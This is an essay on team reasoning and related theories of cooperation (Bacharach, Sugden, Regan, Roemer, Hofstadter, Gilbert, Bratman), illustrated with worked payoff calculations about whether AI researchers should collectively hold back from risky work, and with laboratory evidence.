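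Better motives make it easier for people to believe each other. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, each researcher wants the other to hold back, whether or not she intends to hold back herself. She would promise to hold back in either case, so the other learns nothing from her promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a related game. With averaged payoffs, a researcher who intends to carry on wants the other to carry on too, because that brings 6 instead of 5. She has no reason to mislead the other, who can therefore believe her when she says "I will hold back," if her motives are known. Altruists who can talk may therefore not need team reasoning, as long as each knows that the other is an altruist.

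### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore thinks all this rests on a mistake. Gold and Sugden quote him as saying that anyone who concludes that rational players cooperate in a true Prisoner's Dilemma has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he calls the correct analysis trivial. He recalls that when his mother asked him to suppose everybody behaved as badly as he did, he would silently answer, "I am not everybody; I am just me."

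Binmore's argument depends on what a payoff is. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes how Binmore would fill in the table. We first ask a researcher what she would do if she knew the other researcher would hold back. If she would carry on, we give carrying on the larger number. We then ask what she would do if she knew the other would carry on, and assign those numbers the same way. If the resulting table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, she has told us that she would carry on in both cases, so if she is consistent, she will also carry on when she doesn't know what the other will do. If she holds back after all, we must have written down the wrong numbers.

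Lehtinen objects that a player in the game never faces the choices Binmore uses to define her payoffs, because she doesn't know what the other player has done. If choices made outside the game count, we could also ask her to choose between both players holding back and both carrying on, and she would choose both holding back. But Lehtinen agrees with Binmore's conclusion. Carrying on is rational because it is dominant, and if someone holds back, the table must have left out something that matters to her.

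Gold and Sugden accept most of this too. They read the payoffs as what each player wants to achieve if she sees herself as an individual agent, and they agree that such a player should carry on. But they reject Binmore's assumption that she has to see herself that way. If she treats the game as a problem for the two of them, the payoffs that matter are the pair's. Binmore could repeat his point that she is then playing a different game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that a researcher who holds back is not acting on the individual payoffs in the table.

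Hi-Lo is a better test because changing the players' motives in the ways described above doesn't make high the only rational choice. Binmore (2006) instead explains coordination by habit. *Why do people cooperate?* describes social norms as having evolved to select one equilibrium among several in the games of everyday life. Most of these games are repeated, so people can sustain cooperation by punishing those who defect, and they bring the habit of cooperating when they first play a one-off game in a laboratory. When an anthropologist had members of the Orma, an East African people, play a game about contributing to a common fund, her assistants at once recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. The Orma contributed generously, although the game had no penalty for giving nothing.

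Norms may well explain how people choose the better equilibrium, but they don't give a rational player an argument for choosing it when no norm exists. AI researchers have no custom of holding back together. On Binmore's account, they could sustain such a custom if they could see who was breaking it and penalize them. Team reasoning could lead them to hold back the first time, if its premises are true of them.

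### Three questions about AI research

Those premises turn into three factual questions about the field, once it is clear who belongs to it.

Simple team reasoning requires every member of the field to think of it as one agent. A researcher may take pride in AI research and worry about where it is going, but still make her decisions as an employee of one company or as a person with a career. If even one member is known to reason this way, the conclusion doesn't follow, though other versions of the theory cover cases where only some members identify with the group.

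The argument can start only if the researchers share an objective and have common knowledge that they do. The two researchers in the table could take the sum of their payoffs as their objective. A whole field might aim at humanity's survival, scientific progress or the prosperity of its own members, and researchers who rank these differently do not want the same thing maximised. Even if they do share an objective, each may be unaware that the others have it, and they will lack common knowledge of it unless they all meet and say so.

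The schema requires one plan to be better than all the others, and this must also be common knowledge. Researchers who all want humanity to survive may still disagree about whether everyone should stop, or only those who do the riskiest work, or nobody until governments can enforce a pause. If two plans are tied for best, the schema leads to neither, even if both are far better than what the field is doing now.

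## What team reasoning says when some do not take part

Everyone in a field of thousands knows that some members reason as individuals, which is enough to block simple team reasoning. A researcher who thinks of the field as "we" still has to decide how to take those members into account. Gold distinguishes the group, whose interests are at stake, from the team, the members who reason on the group's behalf. Theorists disagree about whether the members of a team smaller than the group should act anyway, act only if enough others are likely to join them, or wait until they can rely on each other.

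### Doing the best with whoever is willing

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, tried to reconcile the conviction that each person should produce the best results she can in her circumstances with the conviction that any group should produce the best results it can in its own. He tested theories on a version of Gibbard's case in which Whiff and Poof can each push a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

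If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both have followed act-utilitarianism, but they get 6 instead of 10. If instead each must do his part in the best pattern for everyone, Whiff must push even if Poof won't, and they get 0 instead of 6. Regan wanted an "adaptable" theory, one that avoids both failures. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on the book, quotes his definition, under which the people who satisfy an adaptable theory, "whoever and however numerous they may be", are certain to produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

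Regan proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which acts are right. To see why, suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes in Gibbard's case. They can't both have followed an adaptable theory, because together they could have had 10. So at least one of them, say Whiff, has broken it, and the right act for him must have been to push even though Poof did not. But if Whiff does push while Poof doesn't, he follows the theory and gets 0, when not pushing would have given him 6.

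Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore also covers what people believe and what they are willing to do. Each person should "co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating", to bring about the best consequences possible given how the others behave. He breaks this into five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in the best plan for the cooperators, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Find out who else is willing, understands the situation and can recognise the other cooperators.
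3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or would do in response to the cooperators.
4. Work out the best joint plan for the cooperators, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do your part in that plan.

Bacharach called this kind of reasoning restricted team reasoning. Gold and Sugden's schema for it requires common knowledge only within the team, rather than across the whole group as in simple team reasoning.

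The best plan for the cooperators may be very different from the best plan for the whole group. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Researcher 1 knows that Researcher 2 will carry on. She is then the only member of her team, and she should carry on too, because holding back alone would lower the average payoff. Thirty worried researchers who know that thousands of others will carry on might do more good by publishing evidence or campaigning for regulation than by stopping work.

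A person who finds no other cooperators does the most good she can alone. In Regan's phrase, she is "co-operating with the empty class". Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer can only stand and wait.

The hardest step is to find the other cooperators. A cooperator who counts on someone unwilling may end up pushing the button alone. Two cooperators can also each wrongly conclude that the other is unwilling. Then neither pushes, and each has made the best choice given what the other did. Worried researchers at rival companies could easily make this mistake if each group believes the other is determined to race.

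Regan's remedy is to have each cooperator check that the people on her list have also identified one another correctly. This looks circular, since you belong on my list only if I belong on yours. He replies that cooperators only need to know that each of them will act on her own conclusion about the best plan, and don't need to predict one another's acts. They also need only a few correct beliefs about each other's beliefs, not an endless series, as long as nobody holds a false one further along the series.

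Parfit, who read the manuscript for the publisher, later called the theory extremely complicated and a partial failure, because it doesn't fully explain how the cooperators manage to cooperate. He proposed replacing the second half of the book with one sentence saying that we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could. He thought that in practice each person should estimate what the others are likely to do and act on that estimate. Bacharach found a way to use such estimates within team reasoning.

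### When nobody knows who is on the team

Restricted team reasoning requires the team's members to know who the others are. Bacharach preferred what he called circumspect team reasoning because, as Gold explains, people often don't know this. In his model, each member of the group has the same probability, ω (omega), of being on the team, independently of the others. A joint plan gives each person an act to do if she is on the team. People who are not on the team do what is best for themselves. The team adopts the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

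The members still need common knowledge, but it can be conditional. Gold and Sugden compare them to an underground organisation whose members each know only a few of the others. All have taken the same oath, so each knows what any other member has sworn without needing to know who that member is.

In the running example, a researcher who is not on the team carries on. If the plan is to hold back when on the team, the possible results for the two researchers are these:

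| Who is on the team | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both researchers | ω² | 8 |
| Only one of them | 2ω(1 − ω) | 5 |
| Neither | (1 − ω)² | 6 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives an average of 4ω² − 2ω + 6 for the plan to hold back. The plan to carry on always gives 6. Holding back is therefore the better plan only if 4ω² is greater than 2ω, which means ω must be above one half. With ω at 0.3, the plan to hold back is worth 5.76, so a team member should carry on. With ω at 0.7, it is worth 6.56, so she should hold back.

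This makes a team reasoner more cautious than a public-spirited individual, who should hold back if she thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do so. Suppose that ω is 0.3 and that the other researcher will hold back if he is on the team. An individual who wants the highest average can then expect 5.9 from holding back and 5.7 from carrying on, so she should hold back. But the two would do better, with 6, if they both carried on. The team reasoner compares whole plans, so she can reject a plan even if each of them would have reason to follow it if the other did.

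The formula is written from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know who is on the team. A researcher who knows she is on the team might want to ignore the case in which only the other researcher is. If she does, the plan to hold back is worth 5 + 3ω to her, which is better than carrying on when ω is greater than one third. Bacharach includes that case because the plan is for both researchers, and the other will follow it even when he is the only one on the team.

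In a footnote that Gold quotes, Bacharach treats ω as the product of two probabilities, that a person identifies with the group and that someone who identifies with it team reasons. If 80% of researchers thought of the field as "we", but only 60% of those reasoned as team members, ω would be 0.48 and the two researchers should carry on. Bacharach also assumes that anyone who sees a problem as "ours" gets some sense of how many others see it that way. This is doubtful for the AI field, because a researcher who talks mostly to worried colleagues could greatly overestimate ω.

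### Waiting for assurance

Even with ω at 0.7, a researcher who holds back has a 30% chance of finding that the other has carried on. She then gets 0 and he gets 10, or, as Gold puts it, she has been "suckered". Bacharach accepted this risk. Sugden does not, because he sees team reasoning as a way for people to cooperate to their mutual advantage, which should leave nobody worse off by her own standards. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), he has people act as team members only on the assurance that others have endorsed the same principle. Gold and Sugden call this mutually assured team reasoning. Put simply, it runs:

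1. I am a member of group S, I identify with it, and I acknowledge its objective.
2. We have reason to believe the same of one another.
3. We have reason to believe that each of us endorses this way of reasoning and acts on it.
4. We have reason to believe that joint plan A achieves the objective best.

So I should do my part in A.

A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from what she accepts, by rules she also accepts. She acknowledges the group's objective, meaning she is ready to do her part in pursuing it, but she need not want to pursue it when the others don't.

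The third premise refers to the whole schema, which again looks circular. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of a treaty that takes effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies commits itself at once but doesn't have to act until enough others have ratified. In the same way, a person can endorse mutually assured team reasoning by herself, and her commitment becomes active when she has assurance about the others. Public promises or experience can provide this assurance. For example, someone who lives where people usually give directions to strangers may take the custom as evidence that others reason as a team.

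Gold stresses that endorsement and assurance are separate. A researcher could be confident that all her rivals will hold back and see this only as her chance to get ahead. Another could spend years ready to hold back without learning that others are ready too.

Suppose each researcher in the running example signs the treaty with probability ω, and it binds them only if both sign. Both hold back with probability ω² and otherwise both carry on, so the average payoff is 6 + 2ω². This is 6.18 when ω is 0.3 and 6.98 when ω is 0.7. The average is never less than 6, because neither researcher holds back alone.

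Without a way to exchange these commitments, or some other ground for assurance, Sugden's team reasoners carry on, even with ω at 0.95, where Bacharach's plan is worth 7.71. Gold concludes that Sugden's version doesn't maximise expected utility under uncertainty. Sugden's version is also stricter than the treaty in that it requires every member of S, while the treaty requires only enough countries. A researcher can't use the schema for the whole field if she knows of even one colleague who rejects it, but she could use it for a smaller group, such as the people who have made the commitment.

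### When one person's restraint already helps

So far, a researcher who holds back alone has made things worse for the pair. Suppose instead that her restraint slows dangerous work enough to make the other researcher safer. She still gets 0, but he now gets 14, because he is also ahead of her. Their average is 7, which is better than the 6 each they get if both carry on. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because whatever the other does, each does better by carrying on. The 8 each they get if both hold back is also still better than an even chance of 14 or 0.

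Bacharach's plan is now worth 6 + 2ω, which is more than 6 whenever ω is above zero. A team member should therefore hold back even if she thinks the other almost certainly won't. If she knows he won't, she should still hold back under restricted team reasoning.

Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, work through a similar game between two colleagues. The colleagues' average payoff is 3 if both work hard, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each has a one-in-three chance of acting as a team member, and otherwise does the minimum. Their expected average payoff is 1.67 if the plan is for both to work hard whenever they act as team members, 1.33 if it is for only one to do so, and 1 if it is for neither. A team member should therefore work hard, even though her colleague will probably do the minimum.

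The next table compares Bacharach's plan with the treaty in both versions of the researchers' game. If both carry on, they get 6.

| Plan | Value at ω = 0.3 | Value at ω = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint by one makes things worse (average of 5)** | | |
| Hold back if on the team | 5.76 | 6.56 |
| Hold back only if both have committed | 6.18 | 6.98 |
| **Restraint by one already helps (average of 7)** | | |
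| Hold back if on the team | 6.60 | 7.40 |
| Hold back only if both have committed | 6.18 | 6.98 |

Where one person's restraint does harm, the two are better off making their commitments conditional. Where it helps, the condition leaves them worse off, because it stops a willing researcher from acting alone. Sugden would keep the condition anyway. According to Gold, Sugden later proposed measuring mutual advantage relative to the payoff that each player can guarantee herself. In this game, a researcher can guarantee herself 6 by carrying on, while holding back alone leaves her with 0. Bacharach put no such limit on what a group might aim at. Gold notes that Bacharach thought identification with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause.

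Much of the disagreement about what a worried AI researcher should do depends on whether her leaving alone would make the work safer or more dangerous. If someone less careful would take over her work, a follower of Bacharach and a follower of Sugden can both tell her to stay until enough others are likely to move, though Sugden's follower will want better evidence that they are. If her leaving would make the work a little safer, and the group would gain more than she would lose, Bacharach's follower will tell her to leave now, while Sugden's will let her wait for the others. Researchers and companies often say that they would stop if their rivals did. That is a good reason to carry on in the meantime if stopping alone would be dangerous. If stopping alone would already help, they are making a claim about who should bear the loss, and they would have to defend that claim.

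### From two people to a large group

With more people, a plan can fail even though many take part. Suppose ten researchers together gain 100 if at least seven of them hold back, and each one who holds back reduces the group's total by 5, whether or not the plan succeeds. If they know that exactly six are willing to hold back, then under restricted team reasoning all six should carry on, since holding back would lose the group 30 and achieve nothing. If they know that seven are willing, those seven should hold back, for a net gain of 65.

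If the researchers know only ω, the chance that each of them is on the team, the expected value of holding back when on the team is 100 times the chance that at least seven are on it, minus 50ω. Carrying on is worth 0. The last column shows what the researchers can expect if their commitments bind only once seven people have signed, where ω is the chance that each of them signs.

| ω | Chance of at least seven | Hold back if on the team | Hold back only once seven have signed |
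|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | −8 | +11 |
| 0.7 | 65% | +30 | +39 |
| 0.9 | 99% | +54 | +54 |

The plan without a condition breaks even at an ω of about 0.56. The condition helps most when success is uncertain, because people are then most likely to hold back without achieving anything.

At 0.9 the group has people to spare. A plan that exempts one person from holding back would be worth slightly more, 54.2 instead of 53.7, but there are ten such plans, one for each person, and team reasoning gives no way to choose between equally good plans. Regan discusses the same problem using a lawn that 1,000 people would like to cross but that can stand only 100 crossings. The people could look for a difference between them that everyone will notice, such as how much each gains from crossing, and let those who gain most cross. Or each could cross with a probability of one in ten. If neither works,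 they can settle for a slightly worse plan that stands out. For the ten researchers, that plan would be for everyone on the team to hold back.

As the group grows, the outcome becomes easier to predict. The table gives the chance that at least 70% of a group hold back, if everyone on the team does so:

| Size of group | ω = 0.6 | ω = 0.7 | ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 65% | 88% |
| 100 | 2% | 55% | 99% |
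| 1,000 | Less than one in a billion | 52% | Almost 100% |

This happens for the same reason that 1,000 coin tosses come out closer to half heads than ten tosses do. When ω is 0.7, the share of people on the team typically differs from 70% by about 14 percentage points in a group of ten, but by only about 1.4 points in a group of 1,000. Success in a large group depends almost entirely on whether ω is above the share that the plan needs. If a plan needs 70% of 1,000 people, raising ω from 0.2 to 0.6 still leaves it with almost no chance of success, while raising ω from 0.65 to 0.75 takes that chance from less than 0.1% to more than 99.9%. This does not apply where every person's restraint helps a little, because each increase in ω then does some good.

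These figures assume that people join the team independently. AI researchers read the same news, and many of them work for the same few companies, so they may well change their minds together. Suppose an alarming event has a 50% chance of occurring, and ω is 0.9 for everyone if it occurs and 0.5 if it doesn't. The average ω is 0.7, but a plan that needs 70% of 1,000 people will almost certainly succeed if the event occurs and almost certainly fail if it doesn't. A researcher should then ask how likely the event is rather than what share of her colleagues would hold back on average.

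An error about ω also does more harm in a large group. Suppose that 1,000 researchers believe ω is 0.8 when it is 0.6, that the plan needs 700 of them, and that, as before, each person who holds back loses 5. About 600 people would hold back, lose about 3,000 in total, and achieve nothing. If their commitments took effect only after 700 signatures, they would find out that they were too few before anyone had given anything up.

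## How "what should we do?" differs from "what if everyone did that?"

Binmore's mother asked him to suppose that everybody behaved as badly as he did. Her test was to imagine everyone doing the same act, and to reject the act if the result would be bad. This is close to team reasoning, but people reasoning as a team compare joint plans, which can give different people different things to do.

### One act for everyone

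This everyday test also differs from Kant's. According to *What would happen if everybody acted like me*, Kant asked whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on her principle, and he tried to avoid arguing from consequences. Most people who ask "what if everyone did that?" are arguing from consequences, and so is a researcher who asks what would happen if everyone in her position carried on.

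Asking "what if everyone did that?" can lead people to reject every option. In a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, Gold recalls the philosopher David Lewis's example of two people whose phone call is cut off. If both ring back, both find the line engaged, and if neither does, the conversation is over. The question therefore counts against ringing back and also against waiting, although the two could easily solve the problem by having one ring and the other wait.

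Two researchers at the same company could be in a similar position. Each can leave and warn the public, or stay and continue safety work. Both want only to reduce the danger from AI, so each cell of the payoff table needs just one number. Researcher 1 is well known, and people outside the company would listen to her more than to Researcher 2.

| | Researcher 2 leaves | Researcher 2 stays |
|---|---|---|
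| **Researcher 1 leaves** | 4 | 10 |
| **Researcher 1 stays** | 8 | 6 |

If both leave, nobody does the safety work, and if both stay, nobody warns the public. Someone who asks "what if everyone did that?" compares only these two outcomes, worth 4 and 6, and concludes that both should stay. A team reasoner compares all four outcomes and finds that Researcher 1 should leave while Researcher 2 stays. Like Hi-Lo, the game has a better and a worse equilibrium, worth 10 and 8, but in both of them one researcher leaves and the other stays.

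A defender of the test could describe the acts differently. If everyone did the job she was best placed to do, Researcher 1 would leave, Researcher 2 would stay, and the result would be worth 10. Likewise, both callers could follow the rule "ring back if you made the original call". Lewis thought that some descriptions of this kind were contrived. They are also not enough by themselves, because the researchers have to compare the joint plans before they know which job each is best placed to do. Everyone can follow the rule "do your part in the best joint plan", but applying the test to that rule is team reasoning.

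### Kantian optimization

The economist John Roemer turned the idea of universal action into a theory of how people choose in games. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2018), his Kantian player asks, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone takes the same action, and no player would prefer that everyone took some other one. A Kantian considers only her own payoff, whereas a team reasoner considers the group's. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, both would hold back, but the Kantian does so because she gets 8 if both players hold back and 6 if neither does.

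Roemer proves that these equilibria are efficient in a large class of games, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Suppose many people fish in one lake, and each person's fishing leaves less for the others. If some other pattern of fishing were better for someone and worse for nobody, the person who fishes least in that pattern would do better still if everyone else cut down to her level. She would therefore prefer everyone fishing that little to everyone fishing the Kantian amount, which contradicts the definition of the equilibrium.

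The proof requires that a player is always helped, or always hurt, when others do more of the action. The table above doesn't meet this condition, because Researcher 2's staying helps if Researcher 1 leaves and hurts if Researcher 1 stays. A Kantian who must choose a single act for both researchers will choose staying, which is worth 6. If she can also choose a probability for both, her best choice is for each to leave with probability 3/8, which is worth about 7.1 on average. She can't choose the plan worth 10, because it gives the two researchers different instructions.

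*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) describes a game in which this lowers the players' payoffs far more. If both choose the same action, each gets 10 or 6, depending on the action. If they choose differently, one gets 200 and the other 100. If they choose separately at random, both using the same probability, each gets about 79 on average at best. If they both see the same coin toss and let it decide who does what, each gets 150 on average. A team reasoner who wants the highest total also needs the coin here, since the two best plans are equally good.

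When people have different preferences, there is usually no single action that all of them would like everyone to take. In a seminar presentation, Roemer (2018) therefore defined a multiplicative version of the test, in which people may do different amounts and nobody would like to multiply everyone's amount by the same factor. For example, if one researcher does 40 hours of risky work a week and another does 10, each asks whether she would like both to cut their hours by a tenth. They take the current division of hours as given and don't consider whether the second researcher should be doing the 40 hours.

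Gold points out that the result also depends on what counts as doing the same thing. In Roemer's model of people who produce something together, changing everyone's effort by the same percentage leads to an efficient result if they share the product in proportion to effort. If they share it equally, the change must be the same number of hours for everyone. Grillo (2026) instead counts strategies as alike if they bring everyone an equal gain. Leaving and staying are then alike in the researchers' table, because both researchers always gain the same amount, so the best plan is no longer ruled out. Gold suggests that Kantian optimization could be seen as team reasoning restricted to plans in which everyone acts alike. The restriction makes it easier for people to agree, since they all rank the remaining plans in the same order, but it can exclude the best plan.

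### Reasoning from similarity

A Kantian asks what she would like everyone to do. Other theories start from a prediction that people like her will do what she does. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, called people superrational if they all reason well, face the same problem, and count on one another to take this into account. He compared them with two schoolchildren in different states who each divide 507 by 13. Neither influences the other, but a child who works out that the answer is 39 can infer that the other will write 39 too. Superrational players of the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise expect to reach the same answer, so they cooperate, because each does better if all cooperate than if all defect.

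In 1983, Hofstadter tried this on 20 friends by letter. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice was used against each of the other 19. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Hofstadter had picked people he considered about equally bright and hoped they would all cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that his choice would not affect anybody else's.

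Hofstadter agreed that it would not, but thought it was still evidence about the others. How good the evidence must be depends on the payoffs. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, let *q* be the probability that the other researcher makes the same choice as I do, whichever I make. Holding back is worth 8*q* to me, and carrying on is worth 6*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above five sixths, or about 83%. If we pick two of Hofstadter's 20 friends at random, the chance that they made the same choice is only 56%.

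Similarity can also make cooperation harder. Hofstadter describes a game invented by Bob Wolf, in which 20 people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other 19 is more than about 89% likely to refrain. Someone who notices that she is 80% likely to refrain, and assumes the others are like her, should put the chance that all 19 will refrain at only 1.4%. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt", because each person's slight hesitation gives everyone a reason to hesitate more.

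Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, developed a similar idea for games that look the same to every player. In a co-action equilibrium, each player maximises her own payoff assuming that the others will choose the same strategy, which may include choosing at random. With the running example's payoffs, both researchers hold back. If a researcher who carries on alone gets 20 instead of 10, each holds back with a probability of two thirds and expects about 8.7. A team that wants the highest average would instead have one hold back and the other carry on, if it could settle who does which and accept that one of them gets nothing. Their average would then be 10.

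Hofstadter considered random choice too, although Sasidevan and Sinha say that his players always take the same action. In his Platonia Dilemma, 20 strangers can each send in their name to try to win a billion dollars, but someone wins only if exactly one person does. If each rolls a 20-sided die and sends in their name only on one particular number, the chance of a winner is about 38%. Team reasoners who know nothing about one another can't do better, because they have 20 equally good plans and no way to choose between them. If they all had a list of the names, the first person on it could enter and be certain to win. But the players would then be in different positions, so the argument from similarity would no longer apply.

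The two kinds of reasoning also give different answers when the other person has already acted. Suppose Researcher 2 has publicly and irrevocably held back. Researcher 1 can learn nothing more about his choice from her own, so their similarity gives her no reason to hold back. She is asking what she should do for herself, so she should carry on and get 10 instead of 8. If the two are a team and want the highest total, she should still hold back, because they then get 16 between them instead of 10.

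### Joint commitment and shared intention

Philosophers who study joint action have mostly asked what acting together consists of. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, answers in terms of joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means they must act, as far as possible, like a single person who has that goal. In the basic case, they become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed and this is common knowledge.

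Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together, and José stops halfway. Gilbert thinks Marta is entitled to rebuke him and demand that he go on, because he owes it to her. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they have an understanding that allows it. In Gilbert's view these obligations are not moral, and people who do wrong together have them too. They hold even if José never personally wanted to reach the bank.

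Michael Bratman instead explains acting together by the plans of individuals. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson, 2017) describes his account, in which each person intends that they do something together and that this come about through both their intentions. Their more detailed plans must fit together, and each must respond to what the other does. In *Two faces of our idea of acting together*, his reply to Gilbert, Bratman argues that shared intention needs no irreducible joint commitment. Bratman (2008) gives the example of two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand who sing together after each has said "no obligations". He thinks they share the activity even though neither owes it to the other to continue. Gilbert could reply that they have agreed that either may stop, as when two people walk together only for as long as it suits them both.

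Gilbert's account differs from team reasoning in the case of the researcher who could leave and warn the public. Suppose the two researchers agreed that both would stay, but then learned that it would be better for Researcher 1 to leave. By team reasoning, she should leave, but by Gilbert's account she still owes it to Researcher 2 to stay until he releases her, though this doesn't settle what she should do all things considered. Since they want the same thing, a short conversation should be enough for him to release her. Gilbert says that a joint commitment gives people a framework for negotiating how to carry it out, but doesn't determine what they choose.

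Bratman's conditions leave a similar gap. If the two researchers intend to reduce the danger together, their plans are compatible whether Researcher 1 leaves and Researcher 2 stays, which is worth 10, or Researcher 1 stays and Researcher 2 leaves, which is worth 8. Petersson argues that a person with Bratman's kind of intention asks "What should I do for us?", and so cannot decide between the two equilibria. He adds that this isn't necessarily a problem for Bratman, who never claimed to solve such games. Bratman and Gilbert both describe how a group works once it has an intention, but not how its members arrive at one.

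Gold and Sugden argue that Bratman's basic conditions for joint activity are too weak. They call intentions collective only when team reasoning produced them. In their example, two people repeatedly meet and want the same valuable thing. By custom, one demands all of it and the other gives way, because a fight would be worse for both. Their intentions fit together, and both know this, so the case seems to meet Bratman's conditions, even though each person asked only what was best for herself. Bratman can exclude the case by requiring that each be willing to help the other if something goes wrong.

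### What a researcher gains and loses

A researcher who asks "What should we do?" instead of "What if everyone did that?" can consider plans in which some people stop and others continue safety work. But she loses a useful check on excuses, because a joint plan can give her a special role that the other question rules out. She may too easily conclude that her part in the best plan is to keep her well-paid job. She can guard against this by asking whether the colleagues with harder parts would have drawn up the same plan.

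Kantian optimization requires less of the researcher than team reasoning does. She needs no objective in common with the others, and a simple Kantian equilibrium never leaves her worse off than if everyone had carried on as before, as long as everyone follows it. A team's best plan may require her to make a sacrifice without compensation. Reasoning from similarity doesn't require her to identify with anyone, but the more unusual her worries are, the less she can infer about her colleagues from her own choice. Team reasoning lets her plan with people who are unlike her, provided she has reason to think they also see themselves as part of the team.

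However, if she works out the best joint plan by herself, she has no standing to complain when others don't do their parts. She would have that standing only if they had committed to one another, and the team question can help them decide beforehand which plan to commit to.

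## Whether people reason as "we", and whether it is rational to

Bacharach and Sugden meant team reasoning to describe how people actually think, as well as how they could. Experimenters see what people choose but not how they got there, so a good test needs a game in which team reasoners and other people would choose differently. Hi-Lo is a poor test for this reason. Almost everyone chooses high, as team reasoners would, but Gold and Colman describe four other ways to reach the same choice:

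- **Cognitive hierarchy.** Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose what is best against a random choice, level-2 players choose what is best against level 1, and so on. High is the best reply to a random choice.
- **Social projection.** People expect others to do whatever they do themselves, much as Hofstadter's superrational players did, so they compare 2 points for high with 1 for low.
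- **Stackelberg reasoning.** People choose as if their partner could foresee the choice and reply to it, even if they don't believe this.
- **Virtual bargaining.** People work out what they would agree on if they could talk, and then do it.

### Cooperation for a pound

According to Gold, many people cooperate and many defect in one-shot laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas. The proportions can depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the game. For *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (2008), Colman, Pulford and Rose recruited 81 people, mostly undergraduates, through the University of Leicester and gave them four short stories. In each story, participants chose one of five ways to award money to themselves and an anonymous partner. Each person's pay was what she awarded herself plus what her partner awarded her.

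In a story about collecting for charity, the two most popular options were to award £5 to oneself and £6 to the partner (the cooperative option), and to award £6 to oneself and £4 to the partner (the selfish one). These two options alone make a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both people cooperate, they get £11 each, and if both are selfish, they get £10 each. If they choose differently, the selfish one gets £12 and the other £9. The same is true of the other three stories, with different amounts. The table shows how much cooperating cost a participant and gave her partner, compared with the selfish option.

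| Story | Cost to self | Gain to partner | Cooperated | Took the selfish option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a crop trial | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

Cooperating helped the partner twice as much in the prize draw as in the charity story, at the same cost, yet fewer than half as many people cooperated. The participants kept their winnings in every case, and the experimenters had told them the stories were only there to make the payoffs clear. But the stories differed in several ways, so we can't tell which detail mattered. For example, the partner was a best friend in the charity story and a next-door neighbour in the prize draw.

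In *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory* (2008), Sugden objects that these games cannot distinguish team reasoning from ordinary goodwill. In the charity story, cooperating adds £1 to the pair's total whatever the partner does. Someone who wants the pair to earn as much as possible will therefore cooperate even if she asks only "What should I do?" and never thinks as "we".

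### Tests against rival explanations

The same 81 people then played five games that came without a story. In one of them, the payoffs in pounds were:

| | Partner chooses C | Partner chooses D | Partner chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose C** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 |
| **You choose D** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 5, 9 |
| **You choose E** | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

The pair does best if both choose C, but the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose E. In all five games, more than half of the participants chose the option best for the pair. Between 76% and 88% of them, depending on the game, expected their partner to choose it too. In the game above, anyone with that expectation could have earned an extra pound by choosing D, so those who chose C anyway weren't simply acting in their own interest.

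Sugden suggested that 50% of the participants were team reasoners, 40% were level-1 players and 10% were level-0 players, according to Jurgis Karpus and Gold's review of the evidence. The next table compares the choices expected from this mixture with the participants' actual choices.

| Game | C (best for the pair): mixture / actual | D: mixture / actual | E (equilibrium): mixture / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
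| 1 (shown above) | 53% / 53% | 43% / 32% | 3% / 15% |
| 2 | 53% / 57% | 3% / 4% | 43% / 40% |
| 3 | 73% / 56% | 23% / 40% | 3% / 5% |
| 4 | 93% / 86% | 3% / 6% | 3% / 7% |
| 5 | 53% / 54% | 3% / 0% | 43% / 46% |

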